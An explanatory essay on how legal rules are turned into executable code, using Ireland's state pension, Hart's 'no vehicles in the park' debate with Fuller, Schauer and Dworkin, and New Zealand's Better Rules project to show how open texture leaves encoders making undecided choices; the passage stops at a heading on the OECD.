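# Open texture of legal rules and the limits of encoding law for machines to follow

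## From statute to running code

Encoding a law means producing a version of it that a computer can execute. Tax authorities and benefit agencies have done this for decades because they handle far more cases than their staff could work out by hand. More recently, developers have built AI systems that read legal texts directly and act on them. Both practices face the same difficulty, which is that the wording of a general rule leaves some possible cases undecided, including cases nobody foresaw. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called this feature open texture. A clerk who meets an undecided case can stop and ask, but a program needs either an answer in advance or a method for producing one on the spot. That answer or method has to come from the encoder, meaning the person, team, firm or AI system that turns a provision (a single section or clause of a law) into something a machine can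 run.

### Statute, regulation, guidance, decision

A statute is a law that a legislature has passed. A regulation is a rule that a minister or agency makes under a power granted by statute. It binds the public and officials as a statute does, but only within the limits of that power. Guidance is an agency's account of how its staff should apply statutes and regulations. An individual decision applies the rules to one person.

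Ireland's contributory state pension involves all four. Its statute, the *Social Welfare Consolidation Act 2005* (Irish Statute Book, 2005), leaves a good deal to regulations. Under section 3, regulations must specify when a person counts as living alone, and any reference to the Act includes the regulations made under it. The statute alone therefore contains only part of the rule. The responsible department also publishes *Operational Guidelines* (gov.ie, 2021) to help its staff assess claims, but such guidance cannot change the law. When the 2005 bill was before the Irish parliament, its sponsor promised the public a simple guide to it and added that the guide was "not intended to be a legal interpretation" (Oireachtas, 2005).

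Deciding officers, whom the minister appoints but who exercise their own judgement, decide individual claims. According to gov.ie's *Operational Guidelines* (2019) for this pension, last updated in June 2025, a claimant who disagrees with the officer has 21 days to appeal. The decision governs that one claim until someone revises or overturns it. The courts rank above all of these. In *The impact of code-driven legal technologies*, the legal scholar Laurence Diver quotes Francis Bennion, an authority on statute law, as saying that only a court can authoritatively declare what an enactment means. An officer may well consult the guidance or the screen long before opening the Act, but that gives neither the guidance nor the screen any legal authority over the Act.

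### One rule, from text to decision

"The pension is payable from age 66" is about as simple as a legal rule gets, but it still goes through six steps between the statute and the payment.

| Link | In the pension example | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Sections 2, 3 and 108 of the Act, with amendments and regulations | Legislature and minister |
| Reading | A view of what "attained pensionable age" means and which other provisions matter | Lawyers and policy officials, sometimes only a programmer |
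| Specification | A precise statement of what the program must do | Policy analysts and software designers |
| Program | Code that compares two dates | Programmers, in-house or at a contractor |
| Data | Date of birth, contribution record | Claimant, employers, records staff |
| Decision | Award, refusal or a request for evidence | Deciding officer or, in some countries, a computer |

An encoder must first find the right version of the text, which takes some care. In the Irish Statute Book's text of section 108, a person qualifies on reaching pensionable age and meeting certain contribution conditions; section 2 sets that age at 66. A statement in the record of the Oireachtas (2013) announced that the age would rise to 67 in 2021 and 68 in 2028, but the 2025 guidelines still give it as 66. If an encoder had built in the announced increases and never rechecked them, the program would now refuse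 people who are entitled to a pension. The most convenient current text is the Law Reform Commission's *Social Welfare Consolidation Act 2005* (2005), which incorporates amendments up to January 2026, though the Commission expressly declines to guarantee its accuracy.

The next step is to interpret the rule, which here means deciding when a person attains an age. In Ireland, section 3 sets this at the beginning of the relevant anniversary of the day of birth. In the United States, the Social Security Administration's *Point at Which a Particular Age is Attained* (2026) tells staff to set it a day earlier, so someone born on 1 January 1962 attains 65 on 31 December 2026. That day can make a difference of a month's benefit. The Social Security Administration's *SSR 63-15* concerned a girl, born on 1 December 1944, who drew a child's benefit on her dead father's record. She attained 18 on 30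 November 1962, so her entitlement ended with October. Had she attained 18 on her birthday, it would have run through November. Other US rules allow either method. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Determination of age*, a public-health rule, agencies count from the birthday or from the day before, depending on the method in the state's corresponding aid plan.

For deciding whether someone owes contributions, the Irish Act allows regulations to treat a person as reaching an age either at the start of the contribution week in which the birthday falls or at the end of that week. A person could therefore be 66 for one purpose and 65 for another on the same day, and an encoder who writes a single age calculation for the whole system may get one of those ages wrong.

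A specification turns the reading into something a programmer can build and a tester can check. For the age condition, it might read "the test is met on any day on or after the 66th anniversary of the claimant's birth". The system also needs a rule for when payment starts. Since 29 September 2006, the pension has been payable from the day a person reaches 66; before that, anyone who reached 66 on a day other than a Friday waited until the next Friday. Since January 2024, claimants may also defer the pension to any date up to age 70. A system that recalculates old claims needs the superseded rule as well as the current one.

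The program itself may be one line, such as `claim_day >= anniversary(birth_date, 66)`. But a person born on 29 February never has a 66th birthday on that date, because 66 years after a leap year is always an ordinary year, and section 3 has no rule for this case. Some date libraries move the anniversary to 28 February and others to 1 March. Unless the specification covers the point, whoever picked the library made the choice, probably without noticing. It affects only one day's pension for a small number of people, but nobody with legal authority made it.

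Even a correct program can produce wrong results if its data are wrong. The claimant supplies a birth certificate and the department looks up the contribution record, sometimes sending an inspector to a former employer when there are gaps. If a person's birth year is known but not the month, the US public-health rule lets an agency adopt an arbitrary date such as 1 July. This is sensible, but once the date is in a database, it looks like any other fact.

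Who makes the decision depends on the country. In Ireland, the deciding officer does. According to Services Australia, Australian law lets the head of the department arrange for computer programs to make social security decisions. The British Social Security Act 1998 also permits decisions by computer, though the barristers' magazine Counsel interprets it as presuming that a human remains responsible for the machine. The British benefits department nonetheless told the law reform charity JUSTICE, for *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* (2021), that the department's automation replaces processing steps and does not make decisions. That distinction is hard to draw when a processing step determines whether the claimant is old enough to qualify.

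### Text to display and rules to execute

People use "machine-readable law" to mean two different things. One is legal text with labels. In a mark-up format such as Akoma Ntoso, the drafter's software tags each part, section and subsection without changing the words of the law. A computer can then limit a search to definitions, follow cross-references, or show a section as it stood on a given day. The UK's official legislation website uses files of this sort. The tags would let a computer find and display section 108, but not work out whether a particular person qualifies.

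A computer needs rules it can execute, which some writers call "machine-consumable". The Dutch tax authority writes such rules in RegelSpraak, a restricted form of Dutch in which every rule has a result followed by its conditions. Catala, a programming language originally designed for French tax law, places each piece of code next to the passage of law it encodes, and a lawyer and a programmer write the code together. Diver regards labelling the parts of a legal text as nearly harmless to the law, because people seldom argue over whether a passage is a section but constantly argue over what it means. His exception is labels that record when a provision came into force, since a wrong date can mislead everyone who relies on it.

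### Three ways to make a machine follow law

With hand-written rules, a person reads the provision and writes out its conditions and results, as in the pension example. They interpret it once, before the program runs, and anyone with the code can inspect that interpretation.

Developers can instead train a model on past decisions. They collect thousands of old claims with their outcomes, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match those outcomes as closely as possible. Nobody writes the age threshold of 66 into the code, but the model may learn it from the old claims, along with any mistake that officers made regularly. If the legislature raises the age to 67, those claims will still reflect the old threshold.

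A language model is a program that developers have trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues, and then trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. Given the relevant sections and the facts of a claim, it can produce an answer with reasons. It interprets the sections anew for each request, so two differently worded requests about the same claim may produce different readings. There may also be no specification for an official to approve beforehand.

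An AI agent is a system, now usually built around a language model, that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions such as searching, running code, filling in forms and sending messages. An agent handling a pension claim might look up the Act, ask for the birth certificate and file the application. Law-following AI is the proposal that developers design such agents to refuse to follow illegal orders or use illegal means, even when the user wants them to. These methods can also be combined. A language model can draft rules that people would otherwise write by hand, and an agent can use an ordinary pension calculator for the date arithmetic.

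### Computational law since 1957

Computational law is the wider field that represents legal rules and legal reasoning in forms a computer can process. Allen and Caldwell, in *Modern Logic and Judicial Decision Making*, trace its logic to Leibniz's idea of a calculus of reasoning, which Boole and De Morgan worked out formally in the nineteenth century. Allen (1957), in *Symbolic Logic*, then proposed that lawyers draft with six logical connectives, among them "if", "if and only if" and two distinct kinds of "or", so that any ambiguity left in a statute would be deliberate. In 1986 Marek Sergot and colleagues published the British Nationality Act as a logic program. *The Legislative Recipe* (Ma and Wilson, 2021) cites that work and continues the history through the plain-English movement to mark-up formats for parliaments. Governments also developed rules that computers could execute as well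 as display, in the Dutch and French tax work and in New Zealand's Better Rules project, which put policy staff, drafters and programmers on one team. Such projects led to Rules as Code, the proposal that governments publish official machine-executable versions of their rules, ideally drafted alongside the text. The newest tools, language models and agents, can work from the statute without anyone encoding it first.

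### Is translation already interpretation?

Following Barraclough, Fraser and Barnes, Diver treats any coded version of a law as one interpretation of it. He also argues that translating law into code gives the translator power. People misread the law all the time. A client who doubts a lawyer's opinion can get another, but when a benefit system encodes a misreading, the claimant sees only a result on a screen and may never learn that there was an interpretation to dispute. Those who write the code also decide when, if ever, a human may override it.

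Allen's best-known example shows how much interpretation a provision can require even before anyone argues over a vague word. Under section 65 of the American Uniform Sales Act, a seller may cancel a sale where the goods have not been delivered, the buyer has defaulted in one of three ways, and the seller gives notice. Each of these three conditions could be read as only part of one sufficient route to cancellation, or as indispensable, so that the seller cannot cancel without it. This gives 2³ = 8 logically distinct readings, and a programmer has to choose one to encode.

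The pension has the same problem. People can qualify by meeting the contribution conditions or, according to the guidelines, by already being on an invalidity pension when they reach 66. The Law Reform Commission's version has a separate section for this second group. But section 108, read alone, could mean that people qualify *only* if they meet the contribution conditions, and code built on that reading would exclude the second group.

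Allen read section 65 together with its neighbouring sections and thought one of the eight versions the most reasonable. He also expected better drafting to prevent many of these ambiguities, and he did not conclude that such choices are inescapable. Ma and Wilson object that his method deals with the structure of sentences but not the meaning of words. It cannot, for example, determine which breaches of contract are "material".

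On the opposing view, many rules are clear enough to translate into code without significant interpretation. The pension formula is a good candidate, since two competent programmers would very likely code it the same way. For someone who starts drawing the pension in 2027, gov.ie gives a blended rate of 70% of the amount under the old averaging method plus 30% of the amount under the new total-contributions method. The department pays either that or the full new-method amount, whichever is higher. Under the guidelines, a yearly average of 47.5 contributions is rounded to 48, which raises a claimant from a reduced rate to the maximum under the old method.

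The legislative drafter Matthew Waddington, whom Diver discusses at length, defends a modest version of this position. He distinguishes what an act says from what it means for someone's rights, and he wants Rules as Code to deal only with what the act says, by bringing out logic that the drafter has already put in the text. The encoded rules of the Dutch tax system are described as "only interpretable in one way", which sounds bolder, but this describes the code and leaves open whether the statute had one meaning before somebody encoded it.

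The age rule gives some support to both sides. The Irish legislature fixed the moment at which a person turns 66, so an encoder who copies section 3 faithfully adds nothing to the rule. For a claimant born on 29 February, however, the result depends on the encoder's choice or the software library's default. How much is left open in this way varies from one provision to the next. One way to measure it is to have several encoders work separately on the same provision and count the cases in which their programs disagree.

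## Why wording cannot settle every case in advance

Careless drafting leaves some cases undecided, and Allen hoped that better drafting would close many of those gaps. Two philosophers argued that even the best drafting would leave some. Friedrich Waismann, a member of the Vienna Circle, introduced the term "open texture" in 1945 for a feature of ordinary words, and H. L. A. Hart applied it to legal rules in 1961. Some of the gaps Waismann described would remain however carefully an encoder specified a rule. More careful specification could close many of the gaps Hart described, though he thought this often unwise.

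### Words that nobody has finished defining

Waismann was attacking verificationism, the theory that the meaning of a statement is the method of checking whether it is true. Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, quote his main example. Someone says that there is a cat next door, goes in, sees the cat, strokes it and hears it purr. Even then, the statement could come into doubt if the animal later grew to a gigantic size or came back to life after dying. It might be a cat with extraordinary properties or a member of a new species. Neither past usage nor a closer look at the animal would settle which, because nobody has ever had to use the word "cat" for such a creature.

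According to Shapiro and Roberts, a word *P* has open texture if there could be an object *a* such that neither the established use of *P* nor the non-linguistic facts determine whether *P* applies to *a*. The object need not exist. Waismann imagined a substance that passes every chemical test for gold but gives off a new kind of radiation. He accepted that such things do not happen, but thought the possibility was enough to give "gold" an open texture. People define gold only in the respects that matter to them, such as how it differs from other metals.

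Gold may be a poor example, because chemists now define it by atomic number, and many philosophers think that science will find the true boundaries of natural kinds whatever speakers have in mind. Shapiro and Roberts take no side on this, but they find Waismann's claim intuitively right for man-made things such as cars and houses, and statutes are full of terms for such things. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* objects instead that Waismann did not properly separate questions about what words mean from questions about what people can know.

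Speakers can usually deal with a strange case once they meet it. They can extend the word, let it have two senses or coin new terms. For example, when medicine made it possible for one woman to produce the egg and another to carry the child, people began to speak of biological and gestational mothers. But the new terms have open texture too. Waismann saw the parallel with legislation and called a closed system of laws for all time "a Utopian fantasy" (quoted in Bix, 1991, *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language*).

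### No vehicles in the park

Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, imagined a rule that forbids people to take a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly forbids a car, but Hart asked whether it also forbids bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes. He argued that a general word like "vehicle" must have some standard instance that nobody doubts, because otherwise people could not use it to tell each other what to do. He called these settled cases the core. The core is surrounded by a penumbra of debatable cases, which share some features with the standard instance and lack others.

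Logic cannot settle a case in the penumbra, because it shows only what follows once somebody has classed the toy car as a vehicle, not whether to class it as one. Hart thought that critics who accused judges of using too much logic had misdescribed the fault. The judge they had in mind takes a standard case, picks out some of its features and treats them as the word's meaning in every case. For "vehicle", Hart suggested three such conditions: the thing normally travels on land, can carry a person and can propel itself. Someone encoding the rule would recognise these conditions as a specification. The table applies them to four things that someone might bring to the park.

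| Item | Ordinary speech | The three conditions | What someone still has to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Clearly a vehicle | Forbidden | Nothing, on a normal day |
| Bicycle | Doubtful | Allowed, since it has no motor | Whether cyclists spoil the park for others |
| Electric toy car that a child can ride | Doubtful | Forbidden | Whether the child's fun is worth some loss of quiet |
| Ambulance | Clearly a vehicle | Forbidden | Whether an emergency justifies an exception |

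The test always gives a definite answer, but for the bicycle and the toy car that answer comes from conditions chosen by someone who may never have thought about cyclists or children.

The ambulance raises a separate problem, because it is clearly a vehicle. In *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, Schauer (2008) distinguishes cases where the language is uncertain from those where it is clear but following it would be foolish or unjust. In the second kind, he writes, "our language does not fail us but our law does". He mentions a much older example from the jurist Pufendorf, in which a surgeon breaks a law against drawing blood in the street by performing an emergency operation there.

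### Men, not gods

In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, chapter VII of *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart thought that no one should even want a rule so detailed that it settled every case in advance, because people who make rules have two handicaps.

Legislators cannot know all the combinations of circumstances that the future will bring, and their own aims are partly unsettled. When they banned vehicles from the park, they had cars, buses and motorcycles in mind, and they decided that peace in the park was worth the loss of those. They did not decide whether it was also worth disappointing a child with an electric toy car, because the question had not come up. An official who consults the legislators' purpose will therefore not find an answer. Somebody has to weigh the child's pleasure against the quiet, and doing so makes the original aim more definite.

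Hart also described a world without these handicaps. It would have a finite number of features, and people would know all of them and every way they could combine. Legislators could then provide for each combination in advance. If the world had only twenty features, each either present or absent, there would be 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, which would take a lot of drafting to cover but would not be impossible. Hart called this a world "fit for 'mechanical' jurisprudence" and added that it is plainly not ours.

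Rules for interpreting other rules can reduce the uncertainty but not remove it, because they too consist of general words that need interpreting. Legislators can also fix the meaning of a term by definition, as in the three-condition test. This provides certainty, and Hart accepted that law needs a lot of it. But legislators who do this settle future questions "in advance, but also in the dark", and will sometimes find that they have included cases they would have wanted to leave out.

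Hart still thought that the law mostly guides people through determinate rules that they can apply to themselves without asking an official, so he was not a sceptic about rules. The share of doubtful cases varies with the subject. A rule against killing works because very few circumstances change anyone's view of a killing, and legislators can list most of those, such as self-defence. A rule about which side of the road to drive on works because the choice hardly matters so long as everybody knows it. Reasonable care is at the other extreme, because the precautions worth taking depend on how burdensome they are in the particular case. Stopping to look and listen at a crossing is little trouble, Hart wrote, unless the car is taking a man who is bleeding to death to hospital.

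### Vagueness, ambiguity and discretion

Lawyers often use "open texture" loosely to mean any uncertainty in a rule. People who encode law for machines should distinguish between several kinds of uncertainty, because they need different remedies.

A term is vague when it has no sharp boundary among cases everybody can already foresee. In the 1990s a Montana statute required drivers only to keep to a "reasonable and prudent" speed. Anyone could foresee a car doing 85 miles an hour on an empty road, but the statute gave no way to tell whether that was too fast. The state's courts struck the provision down in 1998. A legislature can cure this sort of vagueness by setting a numerical limit. Waismann distinguished vagueness from open texture on this basis, saying that more accurate rules can remedy vagueness but not open texture.

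Ambiguity means that the same words have two or more distinct meanings. In *Muscarello v. United States* (1998), the US Supreme Court had to apply a statute that punishes someone who "carries a firearm" in connection with a drug crime. A person can carry a gun on the body or in a car. Virginia Law Weekly's *Corpus Linguistics and Legal Interpretation* reports judge Thomas Lee's complaint that the transport sense was treated as "primary" because it came first in the dictionary, when it came first only because it was the oldest on record. Each sense of "carries" is fairly precise, so the encoder has to choose between two clear rules. Allen's eight readings of the sales statute also result from ambiguity, but in the sentence structure rather than in a single word.

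A legislature grants discretion when it deliberately leaves a choice to someone else. Hart's example is a statute that requires an industry to charge only a "fair rate" and leaves an administrative body to specify what that means. He thought there was no uniquely correct answer, only a reasonable compromise between conflicting interests. American custody statutes that require courts to follow the "best interests" of the child are similar. Schauer classes them as vague, but they are surely both vague and grants of discretion. A programmer who writes a formula for a fair rate may produce a sensible one, but would be making a choice that the legislature assigned to the administrative body.

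Open texture can appear in a term that had seemed clear. A statute that gives a right to a child's "mother" would have raised little doubt about who that was until medicine made it possible for one woman to carry a child conceived from another's egg. In *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), which Schauer thinks was the source of Hart's example of a rule banning vehicles from a park, the Supreme Court held that a federal statute against taking stolen vehicles across state lines did not cover a stolen aeroplane. The case fits Hart's idea of open texture better than Waismann's, since Congress could have imagined a stolen aeroplane when it passed the statute.

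### Fuller's truck

The legal philosopher Lon Fuller replied to Hart in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958), published in the same volume of the *Harvard Law Review*. He largely accepted the penumbra but denied that words alone ever fix the core. He imagined that some local patriots want to mount a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. Other citizens think it an eyesore and invoke the ban on vehicles. Fuller asked whether the truck falls within the core or the penumbra.

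Fuller argued that the ordinary car is an easy case only because excluding it makes sense under every plausible purpose of the rule. A noisy car has to stay out whether the rule protects quiet or the safety of walkers, so nobody notices that they have consulted the purpose. His second example is a statute that fines anyone who sleeps in a railway station. A passenger waiting for a delayed train at 3 a.m. sits upright and snores gently. Another man has settled down with a blanket and pillow, but the police arrest him before he falls asleep. Fuller asked whether a judge who fined the second man and released the first would be unfaithful to the law. A program that checked only whether each man was asleep would fine the passenger and release the man with the blanket.

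Schauer replies that Fuller's example works only because words carry meaning apart from purpose. If the patriots had wanted to plant poppies, nobody would have thought of the ban on vehicles. The truck is troubling because it is a vehicle, or very nearly one. Since a truck fixed to a pedestal has arguably stopped being a vehicle, Schauer prefers the railway station example, in which the passenger was undoubtedly asleep. Fuller also accused Hart of building a theory on single words, which Schauer thinks is unfair because Hart's argument does not depend on taking words one at a time.

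In 1983 Hart conceded that a legal system could use purpose or intention, as well as language, to mark off the core. This narrowed his disagreement with Fuller, who held that law must always look to purpose, whereas Hart held that it may. Even the narrower disagreement is a problem for someone writing code. An attentive encoder can flag a doubtful case such as the bicycle because it looks doubtful. But the memorial truck and the ambulance meet every condition in the specification, and nothing in the program's inputs marks them as unusual.

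### How far plain words go

Schauer thinks both men missed how many cases plain wording settles. Lawyers tend to forget this because they spend their time on the disputes that reach court, which are an unrepresentative sample. His example is the driver of a pickup truck, with family and picnic on board, who sees the sign at the park entrance and turns round. He also says he can get more from a first reading of a New Zealand statute on corporate insolvency, a subject he knows nothing about, than from a French provision on free expression, which he knows quite well. The shared conventions of English account for the difference.

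Courts sometimes follow a statute's plain words even when hardly anyone wants the result. In *United States v. Locke* (1985), a statute required people to file a document "prior to December 31". Despite the argument that Congress had obviously meant to include the 31st, the Supreme Court enforced the words as written. The correct encoding was therefore `filing_date < december_31`, not the more lenient `<=`.

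Schauer uses such cases against Hart as well as Fuller. Hart had written that a rule ending with the word "unless…" is still a rule, which suggests that officials may always add a new exception. Schauer answers that this describes the English common law, where judges can revise their own rules as they go. A legal system may prefer to accept some bad results rather than let judges, bureaucrats and police officers rewrite rules whenever they think they know better. Whether the ambulance may enter the park despite the sign therefore depends partly on who has the power to make exceptions in a given country, and the encoder has to look beyond the vehicle rule to find this out.

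Even a small share of doubtful cases can matter a good deal in a large system. If an agency decides a million claims a year and one in a hundred is doubtful, it has 10,000 doubtful claims to decide each year.

### Do hard cases have right answers?

Ronald Dworkin, Hart's successor at Oxford, objected that even when the rules do not settle a case there is normally a right answer, which a judge reaches through the principles that best explain and justify the law as a whole. His favourite example was *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), in which Elmer Palmer had killed his grandfather and claimed his inheritance under the will. Both the majority and the dissent in the New York court thought that the wording of the statute of wills entitled him to it, but the majority refused to give it to him. As Pomona College's *Hart on Judicial Interpretation* explains, the court relied on the principle that no one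 should profit from his own wrongdoing, which was not part of the statute. Dworkin took this to show that the law contains principles as well as rules, so a judge who goes beyond the rules may still be applying law.

Hart had considered a similar view in 1958, that the answer to a doubtful case is already "latent" in the rule for the judge to draw out. He thought this view could not strictly be refuted, because it amounts to a proposal to use the word "law" more broadly. He rejected the proposal for two reasons. First, it is less mysterious to say that rules are incomplete and that judges fill them in by reference to social aims. Second, treating every legal question as if it belonged to the penumbra obscures how many questions have settled answers. Schauer adds that *Riggs* is less typical than its fame suggests, since American courts have often let people inherit even when they were in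 some way responsible for the death.

Encoders can probably leave this dispute unresolved. Even if Dworkin was right that there is a correct answer about the toy car, the text of the rule does not contain it. Someone has to work it out from the rest of the law, competent people will disagree about the result, and the program will run on one person's conclusion.

### Language or policy?

Bix argues that most readers have misunderstood what kind of argument Hart was making. Waismann's cases involve events that people can barely imagine, whereas Hart's legislators were thinking about cars and could easily have thought of skateboards or golf carts. A patient drafter could list dozens of such objects, and only then would the remaining surprises start to resemble Waismann's. So the nature of language does not force discretion on judges in the ordinary doubtful case. According to Bix, Hart was giving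 reasons why people *should* apply rules in a way that leaves room for judgement, mainly that fixed definitions go wrong as circumstances change. Thornton (2023), in *Closing In on Open Texture*, also concludes that the two men were describing different things, and attributes much of the confusion to translation, since Waismann's German phrase meant "porosity of concepts" and the English version leaves out the reference to concepts.

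Hart's text supports Bix only in part. Hart called natural languages "irreducibly open-textured", which is a claim about language, but he then set that claim aside and argued that people should not want complete rules even as an ideal. This second argument does not depend on Waismann, and it bears more directly on encoding. If Bix is right, an encoder *can* define "vehicle" exhaustively for a program, and the question is whether that is wise and whether the encoder is the right person to do it. Bix notices that Hart wrote throughout as if "we" both made the rule and applied it. In practice one body usually makes a rule and another applies it, and encoding adds a third party between them.

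### Asking people

In principle, one could find out where the core ends by asking people. *Testing Ordinary Meaning* (Tobia, 2020) compared how people understand words with the results of two tools that American judges use to establish ordinary meaning, dictionaries and searches of large text collections (corpora). By 2018 Tobia had run eight studies with 1,327 participants (999 ordinary people, 230 students at elite law schools and 98 United States judges). Participants who applied their own concept of a vehicle gave systematically different answers from those who used a dictionary definition or data on how people use the word. The pattern was very similar across all three groups, so legal training does not seem to remove the problem.

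The two tools also disagreed, because dictionary definitions tend to be broad and usage data favour the most typical examples. If a vehicle is "a means of carrying or transporting something", an aeroplane is one. But Thomas Lee and his co-author reported on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, that neither "airplane" nor "bicycle" was among the fifty words most closely associated with "vehicle" in their corpus. In other data they found bicycles occasionally described as vehicles, but never aeroplanes. Tobia calls it a fallacy to infer from such an absence that the word does not cover the thing. People have a better word for an aeroplane, so they seldom call it a vehicle. An encoder who looks a term up is therefore making a choice, since the dictionary will tend to produce a wider rule than the corpus.

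Whether something is a vehicle is also a different question from whether it breaks the rule. In *An Experimental Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, Struchiner, Hannikainen and Almeida (2020) tested whether people judge violations by a rule's text or by its purpose, which is roughly the dispute between Hart and Fuller. The text counted for more overall, but the rule's moral purpose influenced people's answers when the conditions favoured spontaneous judgement. People kept closer to the text when the conditions favoured analysis. Encoders work slowly with the provision in front of them, so if the finding carries over to them, they will tend to read rules more literally than an official who has to decide on the spot.

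These surveys cannot settle what a law means, because they report how people use a word, and a statute may use it in a technical sense. Ordinary readers seem to know this, since *Ordinary Meaning and Ordinary People* found that laypeople often take laws to communicate legal meanings instead of everyday ones. But the experiments do give good reason to distrust an encoder who says that a term's meaning was obvious.

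### What a program does with an undecided case

Suppose now that a city puts a barrier at the park gate and controls it with Hart's three conditions:

```
if used_on_land and carries_person and self_propelled:
    refuse
else:
    admit
```

The barrier opens for bicycles because they fall under `else`, which covers everything the programmer did not list. The city council never decided to admit them, and perhaps the programmer did not either. A program returns some output for every input it accepts, so the code contains a decision even for cases the law does not address. The date library that moves a 29 February birthday to 1 March also contains such a decision, though it is less visible.

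A program can refer the bicycle to a person with authority to decide, as a clerk would, if its designers give it a third possible result, such as `refer`. Hart's argument implies a limit to this, because the program needs a test for when to refer, and somebody has to write that test in advance. Programmers can make referral the default, so that the barrier acts alone only on items from a short list of clear cases. The program then refers the bicycle and the toy car, but it fails to refer the ambulance, because motor vehicles are on the list.

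A program's inputs cause a further difficulty. The program receives a fixed set of fields, and within those fields it operates in the finite world that Hart thought fit for mechanical jurisprudence, but that world is finite because its designers left things out. If the gate has no field for "emergency", an ambulance with a dying patient and an ambulance on its way to the car wash produce identical inputs, and no rule based on those inputs can treat them differently. Someone at the gate would have to be able to override the barrier.

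## Choosing which provisions to encode

The designers of the park barrier could have left the vehicle rule to an attendant and automated something easier, such as the closing time. Every encoding project starts with a similar choice about which provisions are worth turning into code, and an agency may administer hundreds of them. New Zealand's government was early to try making this choice and published how it did so. Its account later became the model for advice to other countries.

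### New Zealand's three-week sprint

In late January 2018, a New Zealand government team called the Service Innovation Lab began a three-week project with officials from several agencies, trying to write legislation and code at the same time, an approach they called Better Rules. The lab's *Better Rules for Government Discovery Report* lists a core group of nine. Five came from Inland Revenue, the tax department: three business-rules specialists, a service designer and a legislative drafter. The business ministry sent a policy analyst and a strategic adviser, the office that drafts the government's bills sent a drafter, and a private company lent a software developer.

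The group wanted to close what it called the translation gap. Normally, policy analysts and drafters write a law, lawyers and rules analysts in each agency restate it as working rules, and developers turn those rules into code. Each handover introduces mistakes because the people reworking the text had no part in writing it.

The group tried its method on two Acts. The Rates Rebate Act 1973 refunds part of the local property tax ("rates") to low-income homeowners, up to $620 a year at the time. The Holidays Act gives employees four weeks of paid leave a year. For each Act, the group first drew a concept model, a diagram of the things the law deals with and how they relate, such as a ratepayer who owns a residential property and makes an application. It then drew a decision model, which starts from the final question, such as how much subsidy a person should get, and works back through everything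 needed to answer it. The group used these models to write statutory text, pseudocode (structured English that a programmer can follow) and software. It published the rates rebate code, written in Python, but did not publish the holidays code because by then it had begun to redesign the leave entitlement itself.

The Lab concluded that writing the versions side by side had eliminated translation errors. Its own published samples give some reason to doubt this. The decision model has seven conditions for a dependent child, including that the child is under 18, unmarried and financially dependent on the ratepayer. The pseudocode keeps only age and residence. The statutory formula has a different problem:

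`subsidy = income - base-rate / number of dependants x 10% x payment made`

Neither the statutory text nor the pseudocode shows which part to calculate first. Take a household with an income of $20,000, two dependants and a rates bill of $2,000, with the base rate at $15,000. The developer's code divides $5,000 by 2 × 0.1 × 2,000 and produces a subsidy of $12.50. Subtracting first and then working from left to right gives $500,000, while the usual order of arithmetic gives minus $1,480,000. Even the developer's version pays more to households with higher incomes, contrary to the Act's purpose. To avoid dividing by zero, the code also treats a household without dependants as having one, which nothing in the statutory text supports.

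The Lab described the formula as a simplification and the software as a proof of concept, so nobody's rebate depended on either. But the formula had these gaps even though drafters, analysts and a developer all took part, and people usually consider formulas the easiest provisions to encode.

### Which parts of the law the group thought suitable

The group saw value in encoding provisions that involve a calculation, use factual information to decide who is eligible, or set out a process people repeat many times. One of its examples was a set of regulations that requires 14 steps before anyone can certify raw milk as fit to drink. The group did not think all legislation should become code. A provision that sets up a public body, for instance, takes effect once and never needs to be run as code. The group applied these criteria to parts of an Act, so an agency could encode the eligibility conditions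 and leave the rest as text.

The group also distinguished factual conditions, such as age, from legal conditions, such as reasonableness, and warned that legal conditions make it harder to prove that someone meets a rule. But conditions that look factual can also be hard to encode. The "four weeks" of leave in the Holidays Act is a number and a unit of time, but the Act is written for a standard working week, which many people do not work. If someone works two long shifts one week and five short ones the next, it is unclear what fraction of a week's leave a single day off uses up. Employers, employees and the makers of payroll software had all struggled with this. The provision easily meets the group's criteria because employers repeat the calculation constantly, but nobody could encode it without first deciding what a week is.

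### Two public tools and a harder Act

The Lab turned the rates rebate work into a public calculator, where low-income ratepayers could see how much they could claim and work through the application. Procedural requirements, rather than the calculation, held the service back. According to Digital.govt.nz's *Legislative barriers to digital service delivery*, the team could not redesign the process completely because the 1973 Act required applicants to submit a form and have an authorised person witness their signature. An agency that encodes a formula should therefore also read the procedural sections around it.

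The second tool, SmartStart's financial help page, covered 18 benefits and tax credits for people having a child, spread across two agencies. Belinda Yee reports that the Lab encoded the rules, tested them and built the online tool in three weeks. Yee worked for Data61, the Australian research body that supplied the encoding software, so her account is not independent, but the speed is still impressive. The team worked this quickly partly because it did not encode everything. In a case study published with the Service Innovation Lab's sprint report, Pia Andrews explains that the team encoded only the prescriptive rules, which state definite conditions and results, and put anything that needed human interpretation into definitions and help text. The tool's questions sorted benefits into those a user could definitely get, those they definitely could not, and those that remained ambiguous.

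For many of the benefits, about 80–90% of the rules came directly from legislation. The rest appeared only on agency websites. The team assumed that these reflected agency policy and encoded what it could of them, so some of the tool's answers may have been based only on a web page and not on any provision. Common words also caused problems. "Income" included child support payments for some benefits but not for others. To decide whether someone was "single", the benefits ministry looked at financial, emotional and physical support, which left it unclear how to treat a single parent who was dating. The Service Innovation Lab later conceded that the tool had essentially created another separate version of the rules, when the aim was a single shared version.

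In March 2019 the Service Innovation Lab began a harder trial with the Accident Compensation Corporation, which runs New Zealand's public injury insurance. Over six weeks of half-days, a team worked through some of the entitlements in the Accident Compensation Act 2001. The Lab's *ACC Better Rules Collaboration report summary* describes several previously unnoticed gaps in the Act's logic. Drafters could fix some of them, while others needed further analysis. Closing gaps made the rules longer, although the team had expected a clearer Act to be shorter.

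The team also encoded a part of the Act that requires a lot of human judgement and found this no harder than encoding other rules. This is plausible if the program only records what an official has decided, since a yes-or-no field takes no more work than a date of birth. It would be much more surprising if the program made the judgement itself. The team suggested measuring how much judgement an Act requires by counting the points that call for it, which could help people choose between Acts.

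### The OECD's case for official code

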